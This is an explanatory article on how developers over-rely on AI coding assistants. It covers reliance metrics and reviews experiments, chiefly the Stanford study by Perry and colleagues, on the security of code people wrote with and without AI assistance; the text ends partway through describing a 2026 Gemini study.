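# Overreliance on AI assistants in programming and code review

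## What overreliance means when an AI writes or reviews code

An AI programming assistant writes, completes or explains code using a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Overreliance means accepting the assistant's output when it is wrong. Researchers in software engineering and the psychology of automation study how often developers using these assistants let through faults they would otherwise have caught, whether they feel more confident in their work, and which tools or habits change these outcomes. The same questions arise for people who grade model-written code while consulting a model's list of criticisms. AI companies use their grades as training data.

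### Where AI enters programming

Programmers first used AI at scale to write code. In June 2021 GitHub released Copilot, an assistant that reads a file as the developer types and suggests the next lines. Later tools take a request in plain English and return whole functions. Coding agents can also edit files, run commands and submit changes with little step-by-step direction. By early 2026 AI generated about half of the new code at Google, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Some developers now practise "vibe coding", a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025. They describe what they want, run the result, and keep it if it seems to work. In *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering*, Alenezi (2026) defines the practice as accepting code based on its observed behaviour, without checking it against a written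 specification.

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before the project accepts it. On GitHub and similar sites, the author submits the change as a pull request, a page that shows the lines added and removed, the author's description, and usually the results of automatic tests. Reviewers comment on particular lines, ask for corrections, and then merge the change into the shared code base or reject it. The reviewer is often the last person to read the code before it runs for real users. A coding agent can now open the pull request, and an AI review tool can comment on a change that a person wrote.

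Testing is the last point where overreliance can enter. A test is a small program that runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected one. The part that states the expected result is called the test oracle. eu-LISA, the European Union's agency for large IT systems, notes that generative tools can produce tests from either the code or its specification. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of 100 euros or more, but a programmer has written "more than 100" by mistake. A test derived from the specification will fail at exactly 100 euros and expose the mistake. A test derived from the code may take "no discount at 100" as the expected result and pass.

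### The terms

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. In one of its examples, a programmer accepts generated code with a security hole, deferring to the tool despite knowing enough to act differently. Trust is separate from this behavior, since a developer may distrust an assistant and still accept its code to meet a deadline. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice and concludes that ratings of trust or confidence do not show whether people rely on the AI in the right cases.

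Underreliance, the opposite error, means rejecting correct AI output. It gets less attention, but it also does harm, as when a developer spends an hour rewriting code that was fine or dismisses a correct warning from an AI reviewer.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, is only one cause of overreliance. A reviewer who approves a faulty change because the AI tool flagged no problems shows automation bias, but a reviewer can also read every line and still miss the fault. Researchers who only count accepted faults cannot tell these cases apart, although a remedy for inattention will do little for a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to see the problem.

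Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A developer who feels 90% sure of each of 100 functions is well calibrated if about 90 of them work. Overreliance and poor calibration often, but not always, occur together. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports a Stanford University experiment in which participants who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but believed more strongly that their code was secure.

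### Four outcomes and two rates

If the AI's output is either right or wrong, and the person either accepts or rejects it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is right | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| AI output is wrong | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Each kind of error has its own rate:

overreliance = P(accept given wrong) = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

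underreliance = P(reject given right) = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

The overreliance and underreliance rates have different denominators, so neither determines the other. Rejecting everything the AI produces brings overreliance to zero, and accepting everything does the same for underreliance, so a low rate of either means little without the other.

In this hypothetical example, an assistant offers suggestions for 100 tasks, and 80 of the suggestions are right. A developer working alone would get 58 of those 80 tasks right and 12 of the other 20, for a total of 70. Four ways of working with the assistant lead to quite different results.

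| Way of working | Overreliance | Underreliance | Tasks right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything and works alone | 0 of 20 (0%) | 80 of 80 (100%) | 70 |
| Accepts everything | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 80 |
| Checks loosely, then solves 6 of the 12 rejected tasks | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 78 |
| Checks well, then solves 11 of the 16 rejected tasks | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 87 |

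Accepting every suggestion is total overreliance, but the developer still gets ten more tasks right than by working alone. The assistant is right on 22 tasks the developer would have failed and wrong on 12 the developer would have gotten right. Its other 8 wrong suggestions are on tasks the developer would have failed anyway.

The loose checker shows a contradiction that Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, find in the usual definitions. With 78 tasks right, this developer does better than alone but worse than the assistant alone, which suggests too little reliance. Yet 16 of the 22 errors are wrong suggestions that the developer accepted, which suggests too much. The paper proposes comparing the score with two reference points. The lower is the better of the human alone and the AI alone, here 80. The upper is the score of an ideal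 decision-maker who chooses between the human's answer and the AI's on each task as well as the available information allows, here at most 92 (the assistant's 80 plus the 12 tasks that only the developer gets right). The paper then splits the shortfall from the upper point into a loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and a loss from following it on the wrong tasks. The loose checker rejects one right suggestion in ten and one wrong suggestion in five. A general instruction to trust the assistant more, or less, would not make this developer better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

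Overreliance and net harm therefore need separate measurements. To measure overreliance, researchers must know which outputs were wrong and what people did with them. To measure net harm, they must compare the result with the same work done without the AI. Net harm also depends on how serious the errors are, and the table counts them all equally. The developer alone makes 30 errors and the assistant makes 20, so if the assistant's errors are on average more than one and a half times as harmful as the developer's, accepting everything becomes worse than working alone. That could happen if the assistant tended to produce code that runs properly but has security vulnerabilities.

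Researchers disagree about whether accepting the assistant's answer counts as overreliance on the 8 tasks where both developer and assistant fail. Under the plain definition, it does. A stricter definition, which Raees and Papangelis trace to work by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, counts only cases where the person first had the right answer and gave it up for the AI's wrong one. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) uses the word only for trust in AI advice that is worse than the person's own answer would have been. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten used the plain definition and ten the stricter one.

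The choice of definition can change the reported rate a lot. If the careful checker in the table ends up right on 9 of the 12 tasks that the developer alone would have solved and the assistant got wrong, overreliance is 40% on the plain definition (8 of 20) and 25% on the stricter one (3 of 12). *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, reports a rate of 1.7%, but as a share of all the cases in which the person began with the right answer. On that basis the careful checker's rate is about 4% (3 of 70). So low and high rates from different experiments may describe much the same behaviour. In programming, the stricter measure often lacks the initial answer it needs, because the suggestion appears before the developer has written one.

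Code is hard to fit into the four-outcome scheme for other reasons too. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that measures of acceptance were developed for systems that predict a single label, whereas people use parts of a language model's output, edit them and prompt again. A developer may keep forty generated lines and rewrite three, and the fault may or may not be in those three. Whether code counts as right also depends on the standard used, since a function can pass every functional test and still be insecure. An AI reviewer can be wrong by reporting a fault that does not exist or by missing one that does, and when it misses one, the person relying on it has no statement to reject.

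### What a model's own error rate leaves out

Much of the public discussion relies on a simpler number, the share of a model's code that contains a vulnerability. The best-known figure comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), in which Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested Copilot shortly after its release. They wrote 89 short, unfinished programs, most of them built around weaknesses from an annual list of the most dangerous ones published by MITRE, an American non-profit. Copilot completed each program up to 25 times. The researchers then checked the 1,689 resulting programs with CodeQL, which scans code for known faulty patterns, or by hand where the scan was inconclusive. About 40% were vulnerable, as were 39.33% of the suggestions that Copilot ranked first.

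The design is suited to testing whether Copilot could produce insecure code and under what conditions. Pearce and colleagues call their scenarios artificial because they chose each one so that a naive but working answer could contain a particular weakness. They checked only for that weakness, so a program with a different one counted as safe. They did not check whether the code worked as intended or whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. The surrounding code also mattered a great deal. In a scenario about database queries, adding a securely written function to the file removed all the vulnerable suggestions, while adding an insecure one left only a single safe suggestion.

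The 40% figure is out of date. In *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023) repeated the Python part of the study with a newer Copilot and found 27.25% of suggestions vulnerable, against 36.54% originally. The comparison is rough, because they could not establish which version the first team had used and they removed duplicate suggestions by a different method. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) lists results from other tests, ranging from 25% for JavaScript snippets to at least 62% for C programs. Newer models still write insecure code. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* puts the average pass rate on its security tasks at 56% across more than 100 models, and at 68% for GPT-5.5, the best of the eleven newly tested. Veracode sells security services, and its figures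 are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because its tasks differ from those of 2021.

Even a perfect and current figure of this kind would leave the question of overreliance open. The share of faulty code that a developer ends up with is

faulty share = w × o + r × e

where w is the share of suggestions that are wrong, o is overreliance, r is the share of suggestions that the developer rejects, and e is how often the developer's own replacements are wrong. For the loose checker this gives 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.50 = 0.22, the 22 errors from before. A test on a model alone estimates w and none of the other terms. No developer in the 2021 study chose among the suggestions, edited them or threw them away. Nor did anyone write the same programs without Copilot, so the study offers no human rate to set beside the 40%. Perry and colleagues made this point when they explained why they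 ran an experiment with people.

### Kinds of evidence

Research on these questions draws on five kinds of evidence, and each misses something that another can supply.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | Assign people by chance to work with or without the AI, or with different versions of it | Can show that the AI caused a difference | Short, artificial tasks, often with few participants |
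| Observed session | Watch or record developers as they work | Shows what people read, run and skip | Usually has no comparison group |
| Survey | Ask developers about their habits and confidence | Reaches many people and records their reasons | Captures what people report, which may differ from what they do |
| Project records | Analyse code, pull requests and comments from real projects | Covers real work on a large scale | Rarely reveals why someone accepted a change, or what they would have written alone |
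| Test on models alone | Run models on fixed tasks and check the output | Cheap to repeat for each new model | Involves no human decision |

Experiments come closest to measuring overreliance directly, because researchers can put faults into the code on purpose, known as seeded bugs, and count the reviewers who miss them. The weak point of these experiments is their choice of participants. Of the 47 people in the experiment by Perry and colleagues, 85% were students, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers. It is uncertain how far such results hold for a professional who knows the code base.

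Project records have the reverse problem, since they include the suggestions that developers kept but not the ones they deleted. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) examined Copilot's code in public repositories and, according to Majdinasab and colleagues, found a weakness in more than 35% of snippets. Without the deleted suggestions, that figure cannot be turned into a rate of overreliance, however large the sample.

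## The Stanford experiment on security and confidence

Perry and colleagues compared people who programmed with an AI assistant to people who did the same tasks without one, a comparison that project records and tests on models alone lack. The team released the first version of the paper in November 2022 and published a revised one at a computer security conference a year later. For the revision, they re-rated some of the answers, and several results changed.

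### Design

The team recruited 54 people from two large American universities and four companies, and paid each with a $30 gift card. Seven dropped out or failed a screening question about a short loop. Of the 47 who remained, 66% were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% were professionals. Most (62%) had programmed for five years or less. The team randomly assigned participants to work with or without an AI assistant, at a ratio of two to one because it also wanted plenty of data on how people used the assistant. This put 33 people in the assistant group and 14 in the control group.

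Everyone worked in the same purpose-built editor, had up to two hours, and could search the web, so the control group could use library documentation and other people's published code. The assisted group also had a second pane for sending requests to codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that writes code, and could copy its output into their solutions. They could change the length of the output and its "temperature", a setting that controls how much the model varies its answers. The software logged every request and every copy, and the team recorded the screens of participants who consented. The instructions described the tasks as "security-related programming problems", so participants knew that security mattered.

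Participants attempted six tasks. Perry and colleagues dropped one, displaying a user's text in a web browser, because they found its wording too vague. For the other five, two raters separately judged whether each answer worked and whether it was secure, partly secure or insecure. Their agreement on security, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 across the tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good, but a few answers could have been categorized differently. Perry and colleagues do not mention hiding from the raters which group each answer came from.

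### Results by task

The table gives the number of fully secure answers, calculated from the published percentages, and the difference for which the revised paper reports a p-value. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect.

| Task | Secure with assistant | Secure without | Difference tested | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 6 of 14 (43%) | More insecure answers with the assistant | 0.017 |
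| Sign a message (Python) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 3 of 14 (21%) | Fewer secure answers with the assistant | 0.039 |
| Open files only inside one directory (Python) | 4 of 33 (12%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | More mistakes with symbolic links | 0.019 |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 12 of 33 (36%) | 7 of 14 (50%) | More answers open to SQL injection | 0.041 |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 2 of 14 (14%) | Inconclusive overall | none |

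The clearest result came from the encryption task. About half of the assisted answers were insecure, compared with two of the 14 in the control group. Assisted participants were also more likely to use trivial ciphers, such as replacing each letter with another (p = 0.018). These ciphers can pass a simple test because decrypting the encrypted text returns the original. Other errors were subtler. Participant 1010 received code that used a sound encryption method but did not return the authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient detect tampering. The participant assumed that the tag was unnecessary and submitted the code. The published participant table lists a doctorate, 48 years of programming and a security class for this participant.

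The security risk in the database task was SQL injection. If a program inserts a user's text directly into a database command, someone can type text that the database will run as part of the command. A prepared statement prevents this by sending the command and the data separately. The assistant could write either kind of code but tended to insert the text directly. Perry and colleagues report that 36% of assisted answers were open to injection, compared with 7% in the control group.

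The 7% is doubtful. The revised paper's own ratings table lists 21% of control answers (three people) as insecure, and only that figure fits the share of control answers the paper counts as correct. The 7% and its p-value also appear in the first version by Perry and colleagues, before the ratings changed, so the revised text probably kept an old number. With three insecure control answers instead of one, the same kind of test gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the difference could easily be chance.

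On the C task, the assistant may have helped slightly. The model often returned JavaScript or Go when people wanted C, and nobody copied its output directly. However, assisted participants made significantly more integer-overflow mistakes, where a number grows too large for its storage. In one case described in lecture slides by Perry and colleagues, code handles negative numbers by multiplying them by −1. This fails for −2,147,483,648, the lowest value a 32-bit signed integer can hold, because the highest is 2,147,483,647. A separate 2022 experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, limited to C, was also inconclusive.

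### The directory task, step by step

The directory task was to write a Python function that takes a file path and returns the opened file, but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". It was the only task that stated a security requirement. Participant 1004, a graduate student with 12 years of programming and no security class, first asked the assistant for a function that opens a file at a given path. The code worked. The participant then asked again, adding an instruction not to open files outside "/safedir", and accepted the new function, which returned nothing if the path did not start with "/safedir" and otherwise opened the file.

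The function compares the beginning of the path's text, but the operating system follows the path to a real location. In an ordinary check, the function still seems to do what the instruction asks, because a file inside the directory opens and a file elsewhere does not.

| Path requested | Where it leads | Starts with "/safedir"? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/notes.txt | A file inside the directory | Yes | Opens, correctly |
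| /etc/passwd | A system file outside it | No | Refused, correctly |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | The same system file, because ".." means "go up one level" | Yes | Opens, wrongly |
| /safedir/b/a.txt, where b is a symbolic link | Wherever the link points | Yes | Opens, wrongly |
| /safedir_old/a.txt | A different directory with a similar name | Yes | Opens, wrongly |

A symbolic link is a directory entry that points to another location on the disk. The team tested this case with a link named b that led out of "/safedir". Comparing the text of paths can't catch the redirection, because it doesn't appear in the text.

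The function needs two changes to be secure. It must first get the file's real location from the operating system, with every ".." and link resolved, which programmers call canonicalising the path. It must then compare whole directory names, because "/safedir_old" still begins with "/safedir" after the path is resolved. A function that resolves ".." without following links fixes only part of the problem, and Perry and colleagues rated such answers partly secure. Their definitions cover ".." and links but not similarly named directories, so some answers they counted as secure may still have had that gap. OpenAI researchers later used the same task to demonstrate a critic model.

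In Perry and colleagues' analysis, 73% of the assisted group made a symbolic-link mistake that came at least partly from the assistant, and another 15% made one without its involvement. The p-value of 0.019 is for these mistakes. The revised paper gives no p-value for the difference in secure answers (12% with the assistant, 29% without), and a standard test on those counts gives about 0.17.

People who solved the task securely either already knew about canonicalising paths or came across it while searching the web. The team suggests that assisted participants searched less. If so, part of the harm came from the assistant replacing web searches. A search for how to restrict file access can turn up a warning about symbolic links that the searcher did not know to ask for, while the assistant returned code with no warning.

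### Checking that code works without checking that it is safe

Participant 1008 took more care over the signing task. A digital signature lets others verify who sent a message. The method in this task, ECDSA, uses a new secret number for each signature, and anyone who can predict that number can work out the private signing key. The assistant's code worked once a missing import was added, but it relied on a library with unsafe randomness. The participant used the error messages to identify which library to import, wrote tests that passed, and submitted the answer.

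Those tests could not have exposed the fault, because a signature made with a predictable number verifies just as well as any other. The library's documentation carried a security warning, but the participant could make the code run without opening it. Automation bias does not easily explain this case, since the participant did check the output, though only for whether it worked. The participant had programmed for 44 years but had taken no security class, and probably lacked specific knowledge more than diligence.

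Participant 1045 had a similar experience in C. The participant got the assistant to write in the right language and add commas, then tested the result and accepted it. The tests missed three faults: the storage was one character too small for the text, an integer could overflow, and the code didn't check whether library functions had succeeded.

### Confidence and trust

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "I think I solved this task securely." The assisted group gave a higher average rating than the control group on every task, although its answers were often less secure.

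The first version of Perry and colleagues' paper breaks these averages down by whether the answer was actually secure. The revised version shows the ratings only in a chart, so the numbers below use the first version's security ratings.

| Task | Assisted, secure answer | Assisted, insecure answer | Control, secure answer | Control, insecure answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 3.11 | 3.50 | 3.43 | 2.00 |
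| Signing | 5.00 | 3.43 | 3.33 | 3.11 |
| Directory | 3.25 | 3.94 | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| Database | 3.42 | 2.71 | 2.88 | 2.00 |
| C text | 3.38 | 3.75 | 3.00 | 2.80 |

In the control group, participants with secure answers were more confident than those with insecure answers on all five tasks, though sometimes only slightly. In the assisted group, those with insecure answers were more confident on three of the five. On the directory task, for example, assisted participants with insecure answers had an average confidence of 3.94, compared with 3.25 for those with secure answers. This points to a calibration problem in addition to a general rise in confidence, since assisted participants' confidence was a poorer guide to whether their answers were secure.

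The evidence for that pattern is thin. Some cells contain very few people. Under the revised ratings, only two encryption answers in the control group were insecure, so the gap of 3.5 against 2.0 that the paper highlights may depend on two people's ratings. The paper reports no significance test for any of the confidence results. Comparing only the people who wrote insecure answers also loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because the assistant affected who wrote them. An able programmer misled by the assistant may be more confident than a weak one who failed alone, for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Comparing whole groups avoids this problem and gives a result in the same direction.

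Assisted participants also rated their agreement with the statement "I trusted the AI to produce secure code". On every task, those with secure answers reported less trust than those with insecure ones. Perry and colleagues report averages of 1.5 for secure answers and 4.0 for insecure ones on the directory task, and 1.0 and 3.53 on the signing task. The low averages again come from very few people, since only four assisted participants solved the directory task securely and only one solved the signing task securely.

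Distrust may have led people to check more carefully. But participants rated their trust only after the task, so those who knew the security problem could instead have recognised the assistant's code as faulty and lowered their rating. The study cannot separate these explanations, and telling developers to be suspicious would help only if the first is right. One participant, who described being very weak at JavaScript, wrote, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did". That assumption may have been right about JavaScript, if not about security.

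The team also compared each submitted answer with the most similar code that the assistant had produced for that participant. They found that 87% of secure answers differed substantially from it, and took this as a sign that secure code needed informed editing. Insecure answers varied widely in how much they differed. Secure answers were seldom copies of the assistant's output, but participants may not have reached them by correcting it, since an answer written from scratch or adapted from a website would also differ greatly from the assistant's code.

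Copying varied with the task and with participants' security experience. On the database task, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 7% for those with it. On the encryption task the shares were 22% and 9%, while the two groups hardly differed on the signing and directory tasks. These shares include both good and bad outputs, so they are not overreliance rates, and the experiment is best suited to measuring net harm.

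Only 1% of requests to the assistant mentioned security or safety. About a third closely repeated the assistant's previous output, but such requests were much less common among those that led to secure answers. Participants who changed the temperature setting wrote fewer insecure answers on four of the tasks, for instance 20% against 70% on encryption. The setting may have helped by producing alternatives to choose from, or the people who explored it may have been more careful or more skilled.

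### How strong the statistical evidence is

Besides comparing single categories, the team fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates how the odds of a secure answer change with several factors at once. The odds are the chance of a secure answer divided by the chance of an answer that is not secure. The model took account of whether people had the assistant, had taken a security class, were students, and how long they had programmed. Across all five tasks, the coefficient for having the assistant was −0.6315, with a standard error of 0.331 and p = 0.056. Converting it to an odds ratio gives

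odds ratio = e^(−0.6315) ≈ 0.53

95% interval = e^(−0.6315 ± 1.96 × 0.331) ≈ 0.28 to 1.02

The best estimate is that the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer. The interval runs from a cut of nearly three quarters to no effect, which it only just includes. The p-value of 0.056 falls short of the usual standard for significance, though as evidence it is hardly different from 0.049.

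The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because each person gave up to five answers and someone who knows security tends to do well on several. A standard regression treats these answers as coming from different people, which usually makes the interval too narrow. Perry and colleagues don't describe any adjustment for this.

The team also fitted the model to each task separately. Running five tests makes it more likely that at least one small p-value will occur by chance, so they used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which compares the smallest p-value with a threshold of 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05.

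| Task | Coefficient for the assistant | Odds ratio | p-value | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | −2.14 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| Signing | −2.02 | 0.13 | 0.166 | 0.02 |
| Directory | −0.54 | 0.58 | 0.562 | 0.05 |
| Database | −0.88 | 0.41 | 0.279 | 0.04 |
| C text | +0.97 | 2.64 | 0.254 | 0.03 |

None of the five task estimates meets its threshold. Encryption comes closest, and the estimate for the C task favours the assistant. In the first version, the coefficients for all five tasks were negative. After the team revised the ratings, the database coefficient shrank from −2.09 to −0.88 and the C coefficient became positive.

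This seems to conflict with the p-values below 0.05 in the results by task, which come from chi-squared tests that directly compare the counts in two groups. But the regression merges the ratings into secure and not secure, while each chi-squared test covers one category or mistake, such as insecure answers or symbolic-link errors. With five tasks and several categories and mistakes in each, many differences could have come out significant, and the team reports a correction only for the regressions.

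The chi-squared test is also an approximation that becomes unreliable when counts are small, and only four people in the experiment signed the message securely. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation, gives p-values of about 0.024 for insecure encryption answers, 0.073 for secure signing and 0.072 for database injection, even if the doubtful 7% is correct. The encryption result is therefore the strongest, the signing result is suggestive, and the database result is weaker than it looks.

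Perry and colleagues wrote in their 2022 abstract that participants with the assistant produced "significantly less secure code". Their abstract for a 2023 workshop omits "significantly", which suits the evidence better. Later summaries usually give the direction of the finding without its uncertainty. For example, *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of empirical studies, reports that participants "often wrote less secure code and were more overconfident".

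### A small control group and an old model

The control group had only 14 people, so each one accounts for seven percentage points, and a single answer can change whether a result is statistically significant. If one more assisted participant had signed the message securely, the p-value for that task would have risen from 0.039 to about 0.12. The uneven split between the groups is only a minor cause of this imprecision, since dividing the same 47 people equally would have narrowed the uncertainty by less than a tenth. Greater precision would require more participants in total. An experiment this small could easily miss a real effect of moderate size, and the statistically significant estimates are likely to be too large.

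The participants and setting also limit the findings. Most participants were students, and no colleague reviewed their work. Perry and colleagues note that professional developers may know more about security and have stronger reasons to test. But developers at work may get no reminder that a problem concerns security.

The assistant is also long out of date. Codex-davinci-002 was built to continue a piece of code and had little training in following instructions. Participants averaged 4.6 requests per task, often because they were trying to get code in the right language. A current model may well canonicalise the path without prompting, which would change the share of wrong suggestions and therefore the net harm. That would reveal little about what people do with the wrong suggestions that remain, and people could have fewer reasons to check a tool that is right more often. The same behaviour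 has appeared in at least one newer setting. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports an experiment with 44 professional developers using Copilot, few of whom considered security when they used the assistant, although the researchers had told them it would count.

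## Later experiments on the security of AI-assisted code

Four other experiments have compared code that people wrote with and without an AI assistant, and none found a significant loss of security. Two used assistants built on Codex, the family of OpenAI models that Perry and colleagues also used. The other two, from 2026, tested more recent tools with working developers.

### A linked list in C

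In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues gave computer science students two weeks to finish a shopping-list program in C by writing 11 functions for a linked list, a chain of items that each hold the memory address of the next. They randomly assigned 105 volunteers to work with or without suggestions from a Codex model, and 58 handed in code, 29 from each group. In the assisted group, the editor suggested lines whenever the student paused, much as Copilot does. Three of the researchers then read every function together, without knowing which group it came from, and marked the security faults.

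C leaves memory management to the programmer, so a serious fault can go unnoticed while the program runs normally. One second-year student accepted a suggested function that writes an item's name, price and quantity into a block of memory. The function passed the basic tests but never checked the length of the name, which the program's user chooses, so a long name would overwrite whatever came after the block. The maximum length was given near the top of the file.

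The assisted students did slightly better on every measure of whether the code worked, though none of these differences was significant. For security, the team used a non-inferiority test, a method from medicine for checking that a treatment's side effects stay within a tolerable limit. An ordinary test starts by assuming that the groups do not differ, so a small experiment that finds no difference has shown very little. A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the treatment is worse by more than a chosen margin, and the data must refute this. Sandoval and colleagues chose a margin of 10%:

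assumption to refute: assisted bug rate > 1.10 × unassisted bug rate

If the unassisted students made 20 severe bugs per 1,000 lines, for example, the test would be whether the assisted students made fewer than 22. A bug counts as severe if it belongs to a category on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. For functions that compiled, the assisted students' bug rate was below this limit by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the basic tests, which are the ones most likely to reach users, the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

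The 10% is therefore the increase that the team tried to rule out, and nobody measured an increase of that size. The assisted group averaged fewer severe bugs, by 22% for functions that passed the tests. Later papers are unclear about this, and one lists the result as a "< 10% increase". The study's own abstract errs in the other direction, concluding that these models introduce no new security risks. Working backwards from the 22% and the p-value of 0.06 gives a 95% interval of very roughly 60% fewer severe bugs to 20% more.

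The assisted group had fewer severe bugs per line of code but slightly more per compiling function, 2.21 compared with 2.09 for the unassisted group.

The team also traced the origin of the 564 bugs in the assisted group's code. Students had typed 63% of them, and 36% came from suggestions they accepted, either unchanged or edited. Since students had also typed 60% of the code, the suggestions were about as faulty as their own work. When that is so, the number of suggestions a developer accepts has little effect on the total number of bugs.

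However, one kind of bug spread more easily with the assistant. The code stored the address of an item's name instead of a copy, which left the list pointing at memory that the program may later reuse. The researchers traced this bug in the code of 24 assisted students, and for 17 of them it first appeared in a suggestion. When a student made the mistake first, the model usually repeated it in later suggestions.

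### Two C problems of unequal difficulty

Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, had 25 people, mostly graduate students, each solve one C problem with Copilot and another without it. They allowed an hour per problem and told everyone to write secure code. One problem was to sign a user in, and the other, which proved harder, was to process a file of financial transactions. They checked each working program for a fixed list of weaknesses, 11 for the sign-in problem and 12 for the transactions.

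On the sign-in problem, programs contained an average of 2.5 weaknesses with Copilot and 2.1 without. On the transactions problem, the averages were 5.2 with Copilot and 6.0 without. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.44 and p = 0.36). The abstract reports that solutions to harder problems were more secure with Copilot. This is true of these 18 programs, but it is weak evidence that other programmers would get the same result.

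Asare and colleagues suggest that people who struggle with a problem stop looking for a secure solution and settle for any solution, whereas a model's suggestions do not get worse as time runs out. Consistent with this, participants edited 17% of the suggestions they accepted on the harder problem and 22% on the easier one. But the experiment did not vary time pressure, and it used only two problems, so the effect of difficulty cannot be separated from the effects of their other differences.

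### Professional developers and Java security libraries

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues reported the first of the 2026 experiments in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. They hired 44 professional developers through an online marketplace and gave each two Java tasks, one to do with Copilot and one without. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They balanced task order and Copilot use, so 22 developers did each task with Copilot and 22 without it. Everyone could search the web.

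The simpler task was to open an encrypted connection to a server using Java's standard library. The harder one used OAuth, a system that lets an application read someone's Google data without learning their password. All 44 developers completed the simpler task, in 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without. On the OAuth task, 20 of 22 succeeded with Copilot and 10 of 22 without it, and average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. The gain in working code was significant after adjusting for experience (p = 0.007).

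None of the working or nearly working programs was fully secure. Mousavi and colleagues looked for specific misuses of the two libraries and found little difference between conditions in the main ones.

| Misuse | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Connection: outdated or unspecified encryption version | 18 of 22 | 19 of 22 |
| Connection: accepts any certificate, including a forged one | 1 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
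| Connection: does not check that the certificate belongs to the intended server | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| OAuth: no value tying the reply to the user's own session | All | All |
| OAuth: no proof that the program collecting the access code is the one that asked for it | All | All |
| OAuth: sends data without encryption | None | 2 programs |

The two certificate checks show that the faults arose when the unassisted developers and the model omitted steps that a program can run without. Java's library rejects untrusted certificates by default, and 41 of 44 developers left that protection in place. The library checks the server's name only if the programmer requests it, and nobody did.

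Because no program in either group was fully secure, the experiment could not detect whether Copilot lowered the share of fully secure programs. The team also examined only programs that worked or nearly worked, and the unassisted group had far fewer of these on the OAuth task. The developers who succeeded without help were probably stronger, which would bias the comparison against Copilot. Still, Copilot doubled the number of working OAuth programs, and all of them were insecure.

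### Asking the assistant about security

Although the participants knew that security counted, only seven mentioned it in their prompts, and five of those had copied the words from the task description. Of the two who raised it deliberately, one asked Copilot to review the OAuth code "from a security perspective" but didn't act on its recommendations, which included secure storage for credentials. The other told the model that it was a security expert. The model's first answer still contained all three connection misuses, but after the participant asked it to double-check, the code no longer accepted forged certificates.

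Following that lead, Mousavi and colleagues reopened the 38 chat sessions that were still available and added a final request to improve the code according to security best practices. On the connection task, Copilot corrected the encryption version in 13 of 14 cases and fixed the one case in which the code accepted any certificate. It added the missing server-name check in only 42% of cases, and recommended the check without adding it in 45% of the rest. On the OAuth task, it gave advice about storing secrets, some of it inadequate, and did not mention the session value or the proof of identity.

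The trial indicates that the model could supply some protections it had left out, but that a general request will not produce all of them. It does not show how much developers would benefit, because the researchers wrote the request and no developer had to decide what to do with the answer. Developers can fail at that step too, as the participant who ignored Copilot's review did.

### Free and paid Gemini

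Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. They recruited 189 freelancers and excluded 30 who had not used the tools assigned to them. That left three groups of 53: one without AI, one with the free version of Google's Gemini, and one with the paid version. Each person wrote the parts of a Python web application that let users register, log in, and add or delete links to their websites. The researchers asked participants to pay attention to security but did not tell them the study was about AI tools.

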